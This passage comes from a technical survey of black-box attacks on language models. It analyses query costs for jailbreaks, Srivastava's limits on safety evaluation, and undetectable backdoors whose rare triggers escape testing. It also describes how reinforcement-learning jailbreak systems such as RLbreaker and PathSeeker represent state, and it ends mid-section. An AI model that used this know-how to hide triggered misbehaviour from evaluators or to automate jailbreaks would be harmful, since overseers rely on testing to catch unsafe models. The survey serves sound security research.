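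A well-chosen user prompt can reveal much more. In a related test on GPT-2, Liu and colleagues optimised the user's input to make the system prompts produce different outputs, and the largest group of indistinguishable system prompts shrank to 1%. They needed gradients to find that input and allowed it to be any vector, so an outsider typing ordinary text could not have done the same. They also built a hidden prefix for LLaMA-2-7B that left the opening of a reply unchanged and then inserted a link. Two models can therefore produce the same text up to some point and then behave differently.

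### The same refusal from two different states

A reply would be poor evidence of the state that produced it even if an attacker knew every input. Suppose a model gives the same standard refusal to prompt A 99.9% of the time and to prompt B 80% of the time, and otherwise complies. An attacker who sends each prompt once has about an 80% chance of seeing two identical refusals (0.999 × 0.8), although the model is 200 times as likely to comply with B (20% versus 0.1%).

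Suppose now that the attacker has a single prompt and thinks it equally likely to be of type A or type B. After one refusal, the probability that it is type B is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.999) = 0.44

so the refusal has moved the estimate only from 50% to 44%. A compliant reply would raise it to 99.5%, but by then the attack has succeeded and the attacker no longer needs the estimate.

An attacker with score access would see the difference immediately. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, the log-probability of the refusing token is −0.001 for prompt A and −0.22 for prompt B. An attacker who sees only text can repeat both prompts and count the refusals, but this takes more queries as the probabilities shrink. At a temperature of 0, repetition doesn't help, because the model would refuse both prompts every time.

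Larsen's experiment shows that real models behave like this on some requests. Across 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, responses to 18 to 28% of the harmful requests, depending on the model, varied between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. With the temperature fixed at 1 and only the seed changing, responses to 13 to 24% still varied. Much of the instability was in requests about copyrighted material. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of those were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. All four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion weights, so the rates for leading commercial models may be quite different.

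### Estimating a state from observations

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is engineers' standard way to describe a problem in which someone must act without seeing the true state of a system. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates it with a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot's location is the state, and its sensor readings are the observations. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

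The robot can't know its location, but it can keep a belief, which is a probability for every possible location. After each action a and observation o, it updates the old belief b to a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

T is the probability that action a moves the system from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of observing o on arrival. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

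Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The robot recognises the third square, its goal, but can't tell the other three apart. It starts with a probability of one third of being in each of those three and tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise moves it west. If it doesn't see the goal, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has seen the same thing after both moves, but it is now fairly sure that it is in the last square, which it could not have worked out from its latest observation alone.

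Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic for the past, because once the robot has computed it correctly, nothing else in the history would improve its predictions.

In an attack on a chatbot, the prompts are the actions and the replies are the observations. The state includes the conversation, the hidden text and the model's disposition to refuse. *Metis* (2026), which presents an automated attack, defines the state as the dialogue so far plus an unknown defence, and its attacking program maintains a belief about that defence. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also describes the interaction as partially observed. Its attacking program works from a short summary, which the paper treats as a sufficient statistic while acknowledging that this is an approximation. Neither program can apply the update rule exactly, because nobody outside the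 provider knows T or O for a commercial model. In *Metis* the belief is a qualitative hypothesis, and in *Reject, Remember, Retry* a language model writes the summary.

In theory, an attacker who makes the best use of the whole history can't do worse than one who uses only the latest reply, since the first could ignore the earlier messages. The first can be expected to do better because the model computes its hidden state from the whole conversation, and the latest message is only part of that input. Earlier replies also provide evidence about things that stay the same, such as the system prompt, and this evidence remains useful even if the attacker starts a new conversation.

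Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to have a general system prompt or one written for a cookery website. The cookery version declines 90% of history questions and the general version declines 10%. The user asks a history question and the chatbot declines, so the probability of the cookery version rises to 0.9. The user then asks for a soup recipe and gets one, which either version would have given, so the probability stays at 0.9. Someone who read only the latest reply would put it at 0.5.

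This argument assumes an ideal reader. A real attacking program may draw the wrong conclusions from a long transcript, and older evidence may mislead it if the provider has since changed the model. Only experiments can show whether history helps in practice.

The theory also suggests that attackers don't need to reconstruct hidden states. A predictive state representation, an alternative to the POMDP, describes a system by the probabilities of future observations after possible actions. If two hidden states lead to the same replies to every possible continuation, a text-only attacker doesn't need to tell them apart. An attacker comparing prompts A and B only needs to know that one has a 0.1% chance of success and the other a 20% chance.

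### Worst-case limits on testing

In some cases, even the most skilled evaluator can't learn enough from a model's replies. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers an evaluator who tests a model through its inputs and outputs to estimate how much harm it will do in use. The model behaves differently on certain inputs, called triggers, that are rare in testing but common in use. For instance, a developer might test a chatbot on text that contains little abusive language and then release it to users who often write abusively.

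| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | The probability that a test input is a trigger (at most) |
| δ | The probability that an input in real use is a trigger (at least) |
| L | The difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| m | The number of queries the evaluator makes |

Srivastava assumes that an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on trigger inputs, where its behavior is unmistakably different.

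A passive evaluator draws m inputs at random from the test distribution. The probability that none of them is a trigger is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case the safe and unsafe models produce the same evidence, although the harm they do in use differs by at least δL, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava shows that for one of the two models, the average error is at least

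(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

and that this is at least 5δL/24 when mε is no more than 1/6. Suppose that one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, the evaluator makes 1,000 queries, 20% of inputs in use are triggers, and the model always does harm on triggers and never otherwise. The error is then at least 0.042, when the true level of harm is either 0 or 0.2. This bound is cautious. If two models look identical, the best compromise is to guess halfway between them, which is wrong by half the gap, not a quarter.

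An adaptive evaluator chooses each query after reading the earlier replies. For this case, Srivastava has a random hash function select the triggers, so that each new input has the same probability ε of being one, whatever the evaluator has learned so far. The average error in the worst case is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

which is at least 7εL/32 when mε is no more than 1/8. With the numbers above, that is about 0.00002. The bound is so small because random selection makes triggers just as rare in use as in testing, on average. An evaluator who simply reported no extra harm would be nearly right.

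Triggers can be common in use but almost impossible to find in testing only if someone knows how to produce them. Srivastava's third result uses a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves if f(π) = x. A random pair of n-bit strings satisfies this with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so random testing almost never produces one. Someone with the secret can calculate the right π for any x and make every input in use a trigger, so that δ = 1. An evaluator with realistic computing power can then do hardly better than guessing at telling the safe model from the unsafe one.

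The third result holds only if the evaluator can't compute f. Otherwise they could pick any π, compute f(π) and submit the matching pair. But if the evaluator knows nothing about f, a long random password would hide the behaviour just as well, so the barrier comes mainly from the secret rather than the trapdoor function.

Srivastava also calculates what an evaluator gains from inspecting the model's internals. The number of samples needed then depends on how accurately a probe detects the triggered state, and no longer on how rare triggers are in testing. However, this evaluator receives inputs from real use, which the other two evaluators don't, so the improvement can't all come from inspecting the internals.

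### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier result of this kind for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It can then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. Someone without the key can't feasibly find an input on which the original and altered models differ, even if they can query both. Seeing some of the altered applications doesn't help them produce new ones either.

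According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this holds as long as one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography already depends on the same assumption.

For a simple type of model based on random features, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. This result relies on a stronger assumption about the difficulty of certain lattice problems. Planting such a backdoor requires control over how the model is built or trained. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted only by corrupting the training data don't have the same cryptographic protection.

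### How far the limits apply to attackers

Srivastava's error bounds are about estimating overall harm, which requires knowing how often triggers occur in use. A jailbreak attacker needs only one compliant reply and can usually recognise it by reading it. The attacker could succeed on the next query without knowing whether the model fails on 1% or 20% of real inputs.

A different part of Srivastava's analysis does apply to attackers. If a random rule makes each prompt a trigger with probability ε, an attacker who sends m queries has at most an mε chance of finding a trigger, however the queries are chosen. With ε = 0.001 and 100 queries, that is at most 10%. If the attacker draws prompts independently, finding the first trigger takes 1,000 queries on average, and a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 3,000.

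An attacker's ε depends on how they choose their prompts. Someone who starts from methods that worked on earlier models will probably have a much higher success rate per query than someone who draws prompts at random. The assumption that ordinary replies reveal nothing about the triggers is also doubtful for jailbreaks. Safety training doesn't randomly scatter the prompts that work among those that don't, and a partial answer or a hesitant refusal may show that a nearby prompt is worth trying. Srivastava doesn't claim that typical models behave like the worst case. A model with a deliberately hidden backdoor might, but most jailbreak attackers are looking for weaknesses that nobody planted.

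Measurements suggest that output text gives attackers some guidance, though much less than logits do. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, with attacks that tried to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers or recover deleted knowledge. Attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answer text, about 100 with logits, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning. Adaptive attacks also needed far fewer queries than attacks that kept rewording a request without using the replies, which would not happen if successful prompts were scattered at random. However, one of the two adaptive methods was GCG, which normally relies on gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much an attacker can learn from the replies alone.

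## How many queries replace a missing probability

An attacker who can't read a token's probability can estimate it by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the token appears. If the probability is 1%, estimating it to within about a tenth of its true value takes 9,900 replies. With log-probabilities, one query may be enough. An attacker doesn't always need the probability, though, and may only need to know which of two prompts works better, or may get a compliant reply before estimating anything.

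### Estimating a probability by counting

Suppose that a reply starts with a certain token with probability p, and that the attacker collects N independent replies. The attacker's estimate of p is the share of replies that start with the token. The standard error of this share, its typical distance from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error r, and solving for N gives the number of replies the attacker needs:

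r = √((1 − p)/(pN))

N = (1 − p)/(p r²)

| Probability p | Replies for r = 50% | Replies for r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 396 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 3,996 | 99,900 |
| One in a million | About 4 million | About 100 million |

Rare tokens are expensive because the attacker has to see a token about 100 times to reach 10% precision, however rare it is.

Detecting a small change in probability takes many queries even when the token is common. In the "The dog chased the" example, raising the logit of "ball" from 1 to 1.2 raised its probability from 0.24 to 0.28. The attacker needs roughly 1,000 replies to each version of the prompt for that difference to be twice its standard error.

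If the token never appears, the attacker learns only an upper limit on its probability. After 1,000 replies without the token, the attacker can be 95% confident that its probability is below 0.3%, but can't tell whether it is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

An attacker with score access can read a token's probability directly if the interface reports it. OpenAI's interface reports at most 20 tokens. For any other token, the attacker knows only that it is no more likely than the least likely token reported, unless the interface also allows bisection with a logit bias.

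Reported log-probabilities also vary a little between identical requests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, and the log-probabilities of the first reply token fluctuated around stable averages. They vary partly because a provider processes requests from different users together, which changes the rounding, and partly because successive requests may run on different hardware.

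### When a ranking is enough

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a few replies can replace a log-probability. The researchers wanted to help developers find out whether someone else's chatbot derives from their open model. Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. A derived model should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to text that the original model saw later, and a developer who knows the training order can test for this.

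If the suspect chatbot returns only text, the developer can show it the start of a training passage, sample the next token several times, and count how often it matches the real one. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on OLMo-7B, an open model whose true log-probabilities they could read, using 3 million passages, each cut off after 16 tokens. They then ranked the passages by estimated and by true log-probability, and compared the two rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical.

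| Samples per passage | Correlation between estimated and true rankings | p-value of the provenance test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 0.85 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 0.92 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the chatbot had nothing to do with the developer's model. All three p-values were small enough to count as strong evidence, even with one sample per passage, when each estimate could only be 0 or 1. The provenance test uses ranks, so it doesn't need accurate probabilities, and with 3 million passages, the errors on individual passages largely cancel out. Sixteen samples per passage gave better rankings than four but a weaker test result, so the extra queries didn't clearly help.

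An attacker would probably get worse rankings from the same number of replies. The passages presumably ranged from highly predictable to surprising, which makes them easy to sort roughly, but twenty rewordings of one harmful request may all have less than a 1% chance of success. In that case, all sixteen replies to any one rewording would be refusals at least 85% of the time.

Ranking two prompts takes few queries only when their success rates differ greatly. Suppose prompt A succeeds 0.1% of the time and prompt B 20% of the time. If the attacker sends each 20 times, B has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once and A has a 2% chance, so the attacker will nearly always rank them correctly. If B succeeds only 0.2% of the time, a reliable ranking takes about 12,000 replies to each prompt. An attacker can also ask the model to compare two inputs, as Zhang and colleagues did.

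### The information in one reply

Information theory measures what an observer learns in bits. If a reply either complies, with probability p, or refuses, the average information in the outcome is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If p is the probability of a compliant reply, the average information in a reply peaks at 1 bit, when p is 0.5. When p is 0.01, a compliant reply carries 6.6 bits but a refusal carries only 0.014, so the average is 0.08 bits. When p is one in a million, the average is about 0.00002 bits.

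The outcome's entropy limits how much it can reveal about anything else. How much it reveals about a particular property is the mutual information, the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty about that property. If an attacker thinks a model is equally likely to have a 99.9% or an 80% chance of refusing a given prompt, the attacker starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and one reply removes about 0.10 bits on average. The log-probability of the refusing token would remove the whole bit, because it is about −0.001 in the first case and −0.22 in the second.

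These figures apply to an attacker who records only whether the model complied. The wording of a refusal may reveal more, such as which rule the model applied.

### A proposed bound on attacks

Kaneko and Baldwin used mutual information to propose a minimum number of queries for any attack:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

Z is everything the attacker observes from one query, such as the answer, its logits or the model's reasoning. T is the property the attacker wants to learn, which can be a yes-or-no fact or a whole hidden text. ε is the probability of error the attacker accepts, and I(Z;T) is the mutual information between Z and T. If I(Z;T) is 0.1 bits per query and ε is 1%, the formula gives about 66 queries. Doubling the information per query halves that number.

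The proof assumes that T stays fixed during the attack and that each reply depends only on the prompt, T and fresh randomness. Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that an attacker who weighs each reply as it arrives can come close to the minimum number of queries when T is a yes-or-no property with even odds.

For yes-or-no properties, however, the bound is wrong as stated. If one reply reveals the answer with certainty, it carries 1 bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of nearly 7 queries for an error of 1%. The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The attacker needs enough information to remove the initial uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no property is at most 1 bit, however small ε is.

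The formula also fails when each reply gives little information. Suppose a hidden setting makes a model answer "yes" to some question either 55% or 45% of the time. Each reply then carries 0.0072 bits about the setting, so the formula gives about 920 queries for a 1% chance of error. Taking the majority answer from 541 queries is enough to reach the same error rate.

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a sound bound for a property with K possible values, which holds if all the values are equally likely:

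N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T)

For an attacker trying to recover a hidden system prompt, K is enormous, so this lower bound is high. For a jailbreak attacker, K = 2, which makes the right-hand side negative and the bound uninformative.

### Testing the bound

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula in the experiments described earlier, in which attackers needed about 1,000 queries with answer text alone, about 100 with logits and a few dozen with full reasoning. The targets were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The researchers counted a system prompt or deleted article as extracted if the text closely matched the original, and a jailbreak as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply. They stopped each attack after 2,000 queries, so the text-only figure may be too low if many attacks reached that limit.

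Kaneko and Baldwin's version of GCG changes a suffix one token at a time and keeps the change that most favours words of acceptance over words of refusal. The program reads the likelihoods of these words from the logits if it has them, and otherwise estimates them by sampling replies. Trying every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would exceed the 2,000-query limit many times over, so either the program tried only a short list or the researchers didn't count every trial as a query. The other adaptive attack, PAIR, gives each refusal to a second language model, which rewrites the prompt. The second model also receives the average of the logits when they are available.

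The measured query counts for adaptive attacks fitted the formula closely. If the number of queries N is proportional to 1/I(Z;T), a log-log plot of N against I(Z;T) has a slope of −1, and these attacks gave slopes between −1.03 and −0.97 on all seven models. Attacks that reworded a request without using the model's replies gave slopes between −0.32 and 0.26.

Some of this agreement may come from the way the quantities are defined. In the jailbreak tests, T is whether a reply counts as a success. When success is rare, an attack takes many queries and T has low entropy, which limits the mutual information. If the mutual information equalled that entropy, success rates between 0.1% and 10% would give a slope of about −1.2 regardless of the theorem. The flatter slopes for the rewording attacks also follow partly from the test setup. Those attacks ignore logits, so revealing logits raises the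 measured information but leaves the number of queries unchanged.

The researchers also varied the temperature. Lower temperatures reduced the measured information and raised the number of queries needed, as expected if less varied replies reveal less about the alternatives.

### The distance between two models

The cost of missing probabilities is clearer in the problem of measuring how much two models differ. The total variation distance between two models π and μ is

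TV(π, μ) = ½ Σₓ |π(x) − μ(x)|

where x runs over all possible replies. It is 0 when the models give every reply the same probability and 1 when they never give the same reply. Someone who sees one reply, and knows that it is equally likely to come from either model, can identify the source with a probability of at most (1 + TV)/2. In the "ball" example, the distance between the next-word distributions before and after the change is about 0.04, so the best possible guess from one word is right 52% of the time.

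*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves how many queries this measurement takes. Here n is the length of the reply in tokens, K is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any step, and ε is now the permitted error in the distance. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Access | Queries that are enough | Queries that any method needs |
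|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² |
| Exact logits | n/ε² | n/ε² |
| Noisy logits | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | (n + nσ²)/ε² |

With logits, the researcher samples a reply from one model, then multiplies the token probabilities under each model to get the probability of the whole reply. Comparing the two results shows how much more likely one model was to produce that reply, and an average over about 1/ε² replies gives the distance between the models. With only sampled tokens, the researcher has to estimate each token probability by repeated sampling, and the errors accumulate along the reply.

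For replies of 500 tokens with 20 possible tokens at each step, the number of queries scales 10,000 times worse for the best proven method using sampled tokens than for the one using logits. Only a factor of about 20, the number of possible tokens at each step, is known to be unavoidable, so a better method might remove the rest.

Price and colleagues also ran the same estimator with both kinds of access on an artificial problem whose answer they knew. To reach a typical error of 0.05, the estimator needed about 600 times as many queries with sampled tokens as with exact logits. The gap widened as they required more accuracy.

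Sampling did worse on a real model. Price and colleagues compared two programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, using the same weights for the small model Qwen3-0.6B. With log-probabilities, they measured a distance of 0.586 between the two over 500 tokens. An estimate from sampled tokens fell far short of that even with 250,000 samples per reply. In a typical reply, the least likely token had a probability of about 0.0008, so seeing it again once would take more than 1,000 samples on average.

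In the table, σ is the noise in the returned probabilities, relative to their size. In the comparison of vLLM and SGLang, it ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.019, depending on how the software grouped requests. A single sampled token is also a very noisy reading of the distribution, with a σ² of 19 if 20 tokens are possible. The highest σ² in the comparison was 0.00036, so an attacker would have to average about 50,000 sampled tokens to match one returned probability at that noise level.

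This theory makes the attacker's task easier by assuming that they can request the next token after any chosen beginning of a reply. An attacker who can't write the first words of the model's reply has to wait for the model to produce that beginning by chance.

### Prompts that amplify small changes

A well-chosen prompt can make text almost as informative as log-probabilities for some purposes, such as checking whether a provider has changed the model behind an interface. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) made 290 altered versions of five open models and compared ways to tell them from the originals. They measured each test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

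| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The text-only tests cost at least 1,000 times as much and detected less. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) closed most of this gap without log-probabilities. Its method was to look for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens were almost exactly tied, and send them at the lowest temperature available.

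Low temperatures magnify small differences between logits. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises one of their logits by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, and detecting the change takes about 12,800 replies before the update and as many after it. At a temperature of 0.01, the difference becomes 5, and the probability rises from 50% to 99.3%. Ten replies are then usually enough, because if the tokens were still tied, ten replies would almost never all be the same.

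To find such prompts, the researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial interfaces they tested. The resulting test was about as accurate as the best log-probability methods and cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

The method needs a low temperature, which developers can't set on OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. It also detects that something has changed but doesn't measure any particular probability. A jailbreak attacker could look for a prompt on which refusal and compliance are equally likely, but the model would already comply with that prompt about half the time.

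### What becomes learnable with full logits

Full logits may also let an outsider copy much of a model's behaviour. The extraction attacks on OpenAI's models worked because the logits at any one step depend on a few thousand numbers. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar pattern across whole continuations. They built a matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of continuation and next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the prompt and the continuation, so a row describes how the model would behave after the prompt, whatever text came next.

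In a wide range of models, these matrices had approximately low rank, which means each row is close to a weighted sum of a limited number of other rows. Combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts could even generate a reply to a different prompt.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, proves that an outsider can use this structure to copy a model efficiently. The outsider must be able to send any text and receive the logits of every possible next token. The algorithm keeps a set of reference prompts and a set of test continuations. To predict what follows a new text, it finds a weighted sum of the reference prompts that matches the text on the test continuations, and combines their logits with the same weights. It then compares its predictions with the target model's.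 If it finds a continuation on which the two disagree, it adds that continuation to the tests and starts again. The low rank limits the number of restarts.

Golowich and colleagues contrast this with learning from random samples of a model's text. Even a model of rank 2 can encode a problem called noisy parity. For example, a model could output 100 random bits and then a final bit that shows whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. The final bit is wrong 10% of the time. Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from random examples.

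But the algorithm in this contrast both sees logits and chooses its inputs. An attacker who sees only text but can set the 100 bits can flip one at a time and see whether the final bit usually changes. Repeating each test 15 times to overcome the noise takes about 1,500 queries in total. Noisy parity therefore shows the value of choosing inputs rather than a need for logits.

Rare tokens provide a better argument for logits. Suppose a model gives two tokens logits of 20 and 0 after one prompt, and 20 and 10 after another. The second token appears about twice in a billion samples in the first case and once in 22,000 in the second, so a few hundred samples would look identical. But the algorithm has to combine rows of logits with different weights. If it multiplies both rows by 1/20, the second token's probability becomes 27% in the first case and 38% in the second, so a difference that barely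 showed up in samples now has a large effect on the copy.

The theorem doesn't yet apply to real models at the accuracy researchers have measured, because it requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank d increases, like 1/d raised to a large power. In OLMo2-1B, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1, so halving it would take about 1,000 times the rank. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the method on a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but clumsy sentences.

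### Searching without estimating

Most of these results concern someone who wants to learn a property of a model, but a jailbreak attacker wants a compliant reply. If a prompt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p queries on average to get one success. Estimating p to within 10% takes about 100/p queries, which would already produce about 100 successes.

An estimate of the probability is useful mainly for finding better prompts when the current ones almost never work. Suppose a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and one in every 20 rewordings triples the odds. An attacker who could read the exact probability after each query would try 20 rewordings, keep the best and repeat. After ten rounds and 200 queries, the chance of success would be about 5.6%, and success would take about 18 more queries on average. An attacker who saw only refusals could not tell which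 rewordings had helped, and repeating the original prompt until it worked would take a million queries on average.

In practice, access to scores gives a smaller advantage than this. A token with a probability of one in a million is unlikely to be among the 20 that an interface reports, so an attacker who can see scores may also miss early progress. Text-only attackers can also do better than repeating a prompt that almost never works, because partial answers and earlier successes on other models give them some guidance.

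In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, attacks needed about ten times as many queries without logits. In Price and colleagues' artificial problem, where the estimator had to recover the probabilities themselves, the measurement needed about 600 times as many queries without access to them. The two experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but losing this access seems to hinder attackers searching for a working prompt much less than people measuring a distribution.

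## How learning attackers represent the model's state from text

Some attack programs learn from experience how to rewrite a prompt. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. The agent chooses an action based on a description of its situation, called the state. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to make this total as large as possible:

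r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In a jailbreak attack, an action is usually a way of rewriting the prompt, such as shortening it. A helper language model rewrites the prompt, the target model replies, and the attacker's program computes the reward. After thousands of queries, the attacker can use the trained policy on new harmful requests.

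The attacker has to decide what the state contains, because the policy can't use anything else. Suppose the same prompt gets a refusal once and half an answer another time. If the state contains only the prompt, the policy gives the same probabilities for the next action in both cases. If it also contains the reply, the policy can learn to change the prompt a lot after a refusal and a little after half an answer. But with a larger state, the agent must learn more from the same number of attempts.

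### The argument for using prompts and replies

In *PathSeeker*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe a language model's state in terms of its input, weights, hidden states, logits and output text. Someone attacking a closed model can get only the input and output text. The researchers argue that these two together can serve as an estimate of the internal state, because the input determines the probabilities of the possible outputs and the output reflects the model's internal computation. Their system uses an open text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn the prompt and reply into a vector.

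The claim about access was slightly too strong in 2024, when some commercial models still returned a few log-probabilities. The lack of access to weights also matters less than it may seem, because the weights stay the same throughout an attack. An agent that trains against a single target can learn the effects of its weights, and of any fixed system prompt, without seeing either.

If the weights, system prompt and settings are fixed, the input determines the output probabilities. But this is also an argument for leaving replies out of the state, because PathSeeker sends each prompt as a separate query, so the target's next reply doesn't depend on its last one. With unlimited training against one target, an agent could learn how well every kind of prompt works, and earlier replies would add nothing. In practice, the agent trains on a limited number of prompts, so replies can help by showing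 how the target responds to a request the agent hasn't seen before.

The output only loosely reflects the internal computation. Very different hidden states can lead to the same refusal, and the encoder can't distinguish them because identical texts produce identical vectors. Lin and colleagues claim only that text reflects the model's behaviour "to some extent". They never compared PathSeeker's vector with real hidden states, although several of their target models had public weights.

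PathSeeker's estimate also describes hidden states that no longer matter when the agent acts. After each reply, the system draws a new harmful question at random and selects a new template (the reusable text that surrounds the question), and the target computes new hidden states from the new prompt. The previous reply is still evidence about things that stay the same, such as how strictly the target refuses. PathSeeker separately gives its agents a vector for the new question and template, along with the last reward.

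The encoder itself may lose part of the text, because encoders of this kind accept a limited number of tokens and usually ignore the rest. Lin and colleagues don't report the limit or how they handled longer texts. If they joined the prompt and reply and the limit was 256 tokens, a 300-token prompt would leave no room for the reply, and the state would contain only part of the prompt.

### Six ways to define the state

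Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) introduced RLbreaker in *When LLM Meets DRL*, a few months before PathSeeker. RLbreaker's state is an embedding of the current prompt, without the reply. The researchers argue that replies are long and would add to the computation, and that the reward already takes them into account. They give a similar reason for the prompt-only state in *RL-JACK* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024), which describes a related system with ten kinds of rewriting instead of five.

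Leaving the reply out of the state saves little computation. An encoder turns text of any length into a vector of fixed size, so adding the reply would only double the size of the state. RLbreaker already computes an embedding of each reply during training to calculate the reward.

The omission has a larger effect after training, when the policy no longer receives rewards. If an attempt fails, RLbreaker chooses the next rewriting based only on the prompt, whether the target refused outright or gave a partial answer. A judge model still evaluates the reply, but only to decide whether the attack has succeeded and can stop.

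*xJailbreak* (Lee, Ni and colleagues, 2025) runs the prompt through a version of the open model Llama 3 8B that no longer refuses harmful requests, and uses a hidden-state vector from its last layer as the state. Like the state, the reward depends only on the prompt. It increases as the prompt's vector moves away from the average for 100 harmful prompts and towards the average for 100 harmless ones, provided the rewritten prompt keeps its original meaning. The method uses the target's reply only to judge whether the attack has succeeded. The state therefore describes a substitute model, which may not resemble the target.

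Lee and colleagues found that Llama's vectors worked better than those from PathSeeker's encoder. But when Chen and colleagues switched RLbreaker to PathSeeker's encoder, its success rate changed little, even though the switch affected both the state and the reward. The choice of encoder may matter less when the reward comes from the target's replies.

*TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps RLbreaker's actions and reward but adds a history of up to five earlier steps to the state. For each step, the history contains the prompt's embedding, the action, the reward and four features of the reply: a refusal flag, "perplexity", length and toxicity.

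These features are much cruder than their names suggest. The refusal flag checks for stock phrases, and toxicity is the share of five chosen keywords that appear in the reply. Perplexity normally measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, but here it is the number of tokens multiplied by 0.1, with a maximum of 10. This makes it a second measure of length, which stops increasing at 100 tokens. The other length measure stops increasing at 1,000 characters. Two replies that exceed both length limits and contain no refusal phrases or chosen keywords therefore get the same four values, even if their content is different.

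*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AGR, whose state includes some history but no replies. It adds three numbers to the prompt's embedding, which are the step number, a flag for the end of the attempt and the last action. Training requires an open model because the reward comes from the target's attention values, which measure how strongly the model draws on harmful words in the prompt and in its own reasoning as it writes the reply.

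| System | Contents of the state | Use of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| RLbreaker, RL-JACK | Embedding of the prompt | Reward in training, and deciding when to stop |
| PathSeeker | Embedding of the last prompt and reply, with the next question and template and the last reward given separately | State and reward |
| xJailbreak | The prompt's last-layer vector in an open Llama model | Deciding whether the attack succeeded |
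| TrailBlazer | Embedding of the prompt, plus earlier prompts, actions, rewards and reply features | State and reward |
| AGR | Embedding of the prompt, step number, end flag and last action | Reward in training, through the target's attention values, and deciding whether the attack succeeded |

### Rewards computed from replies

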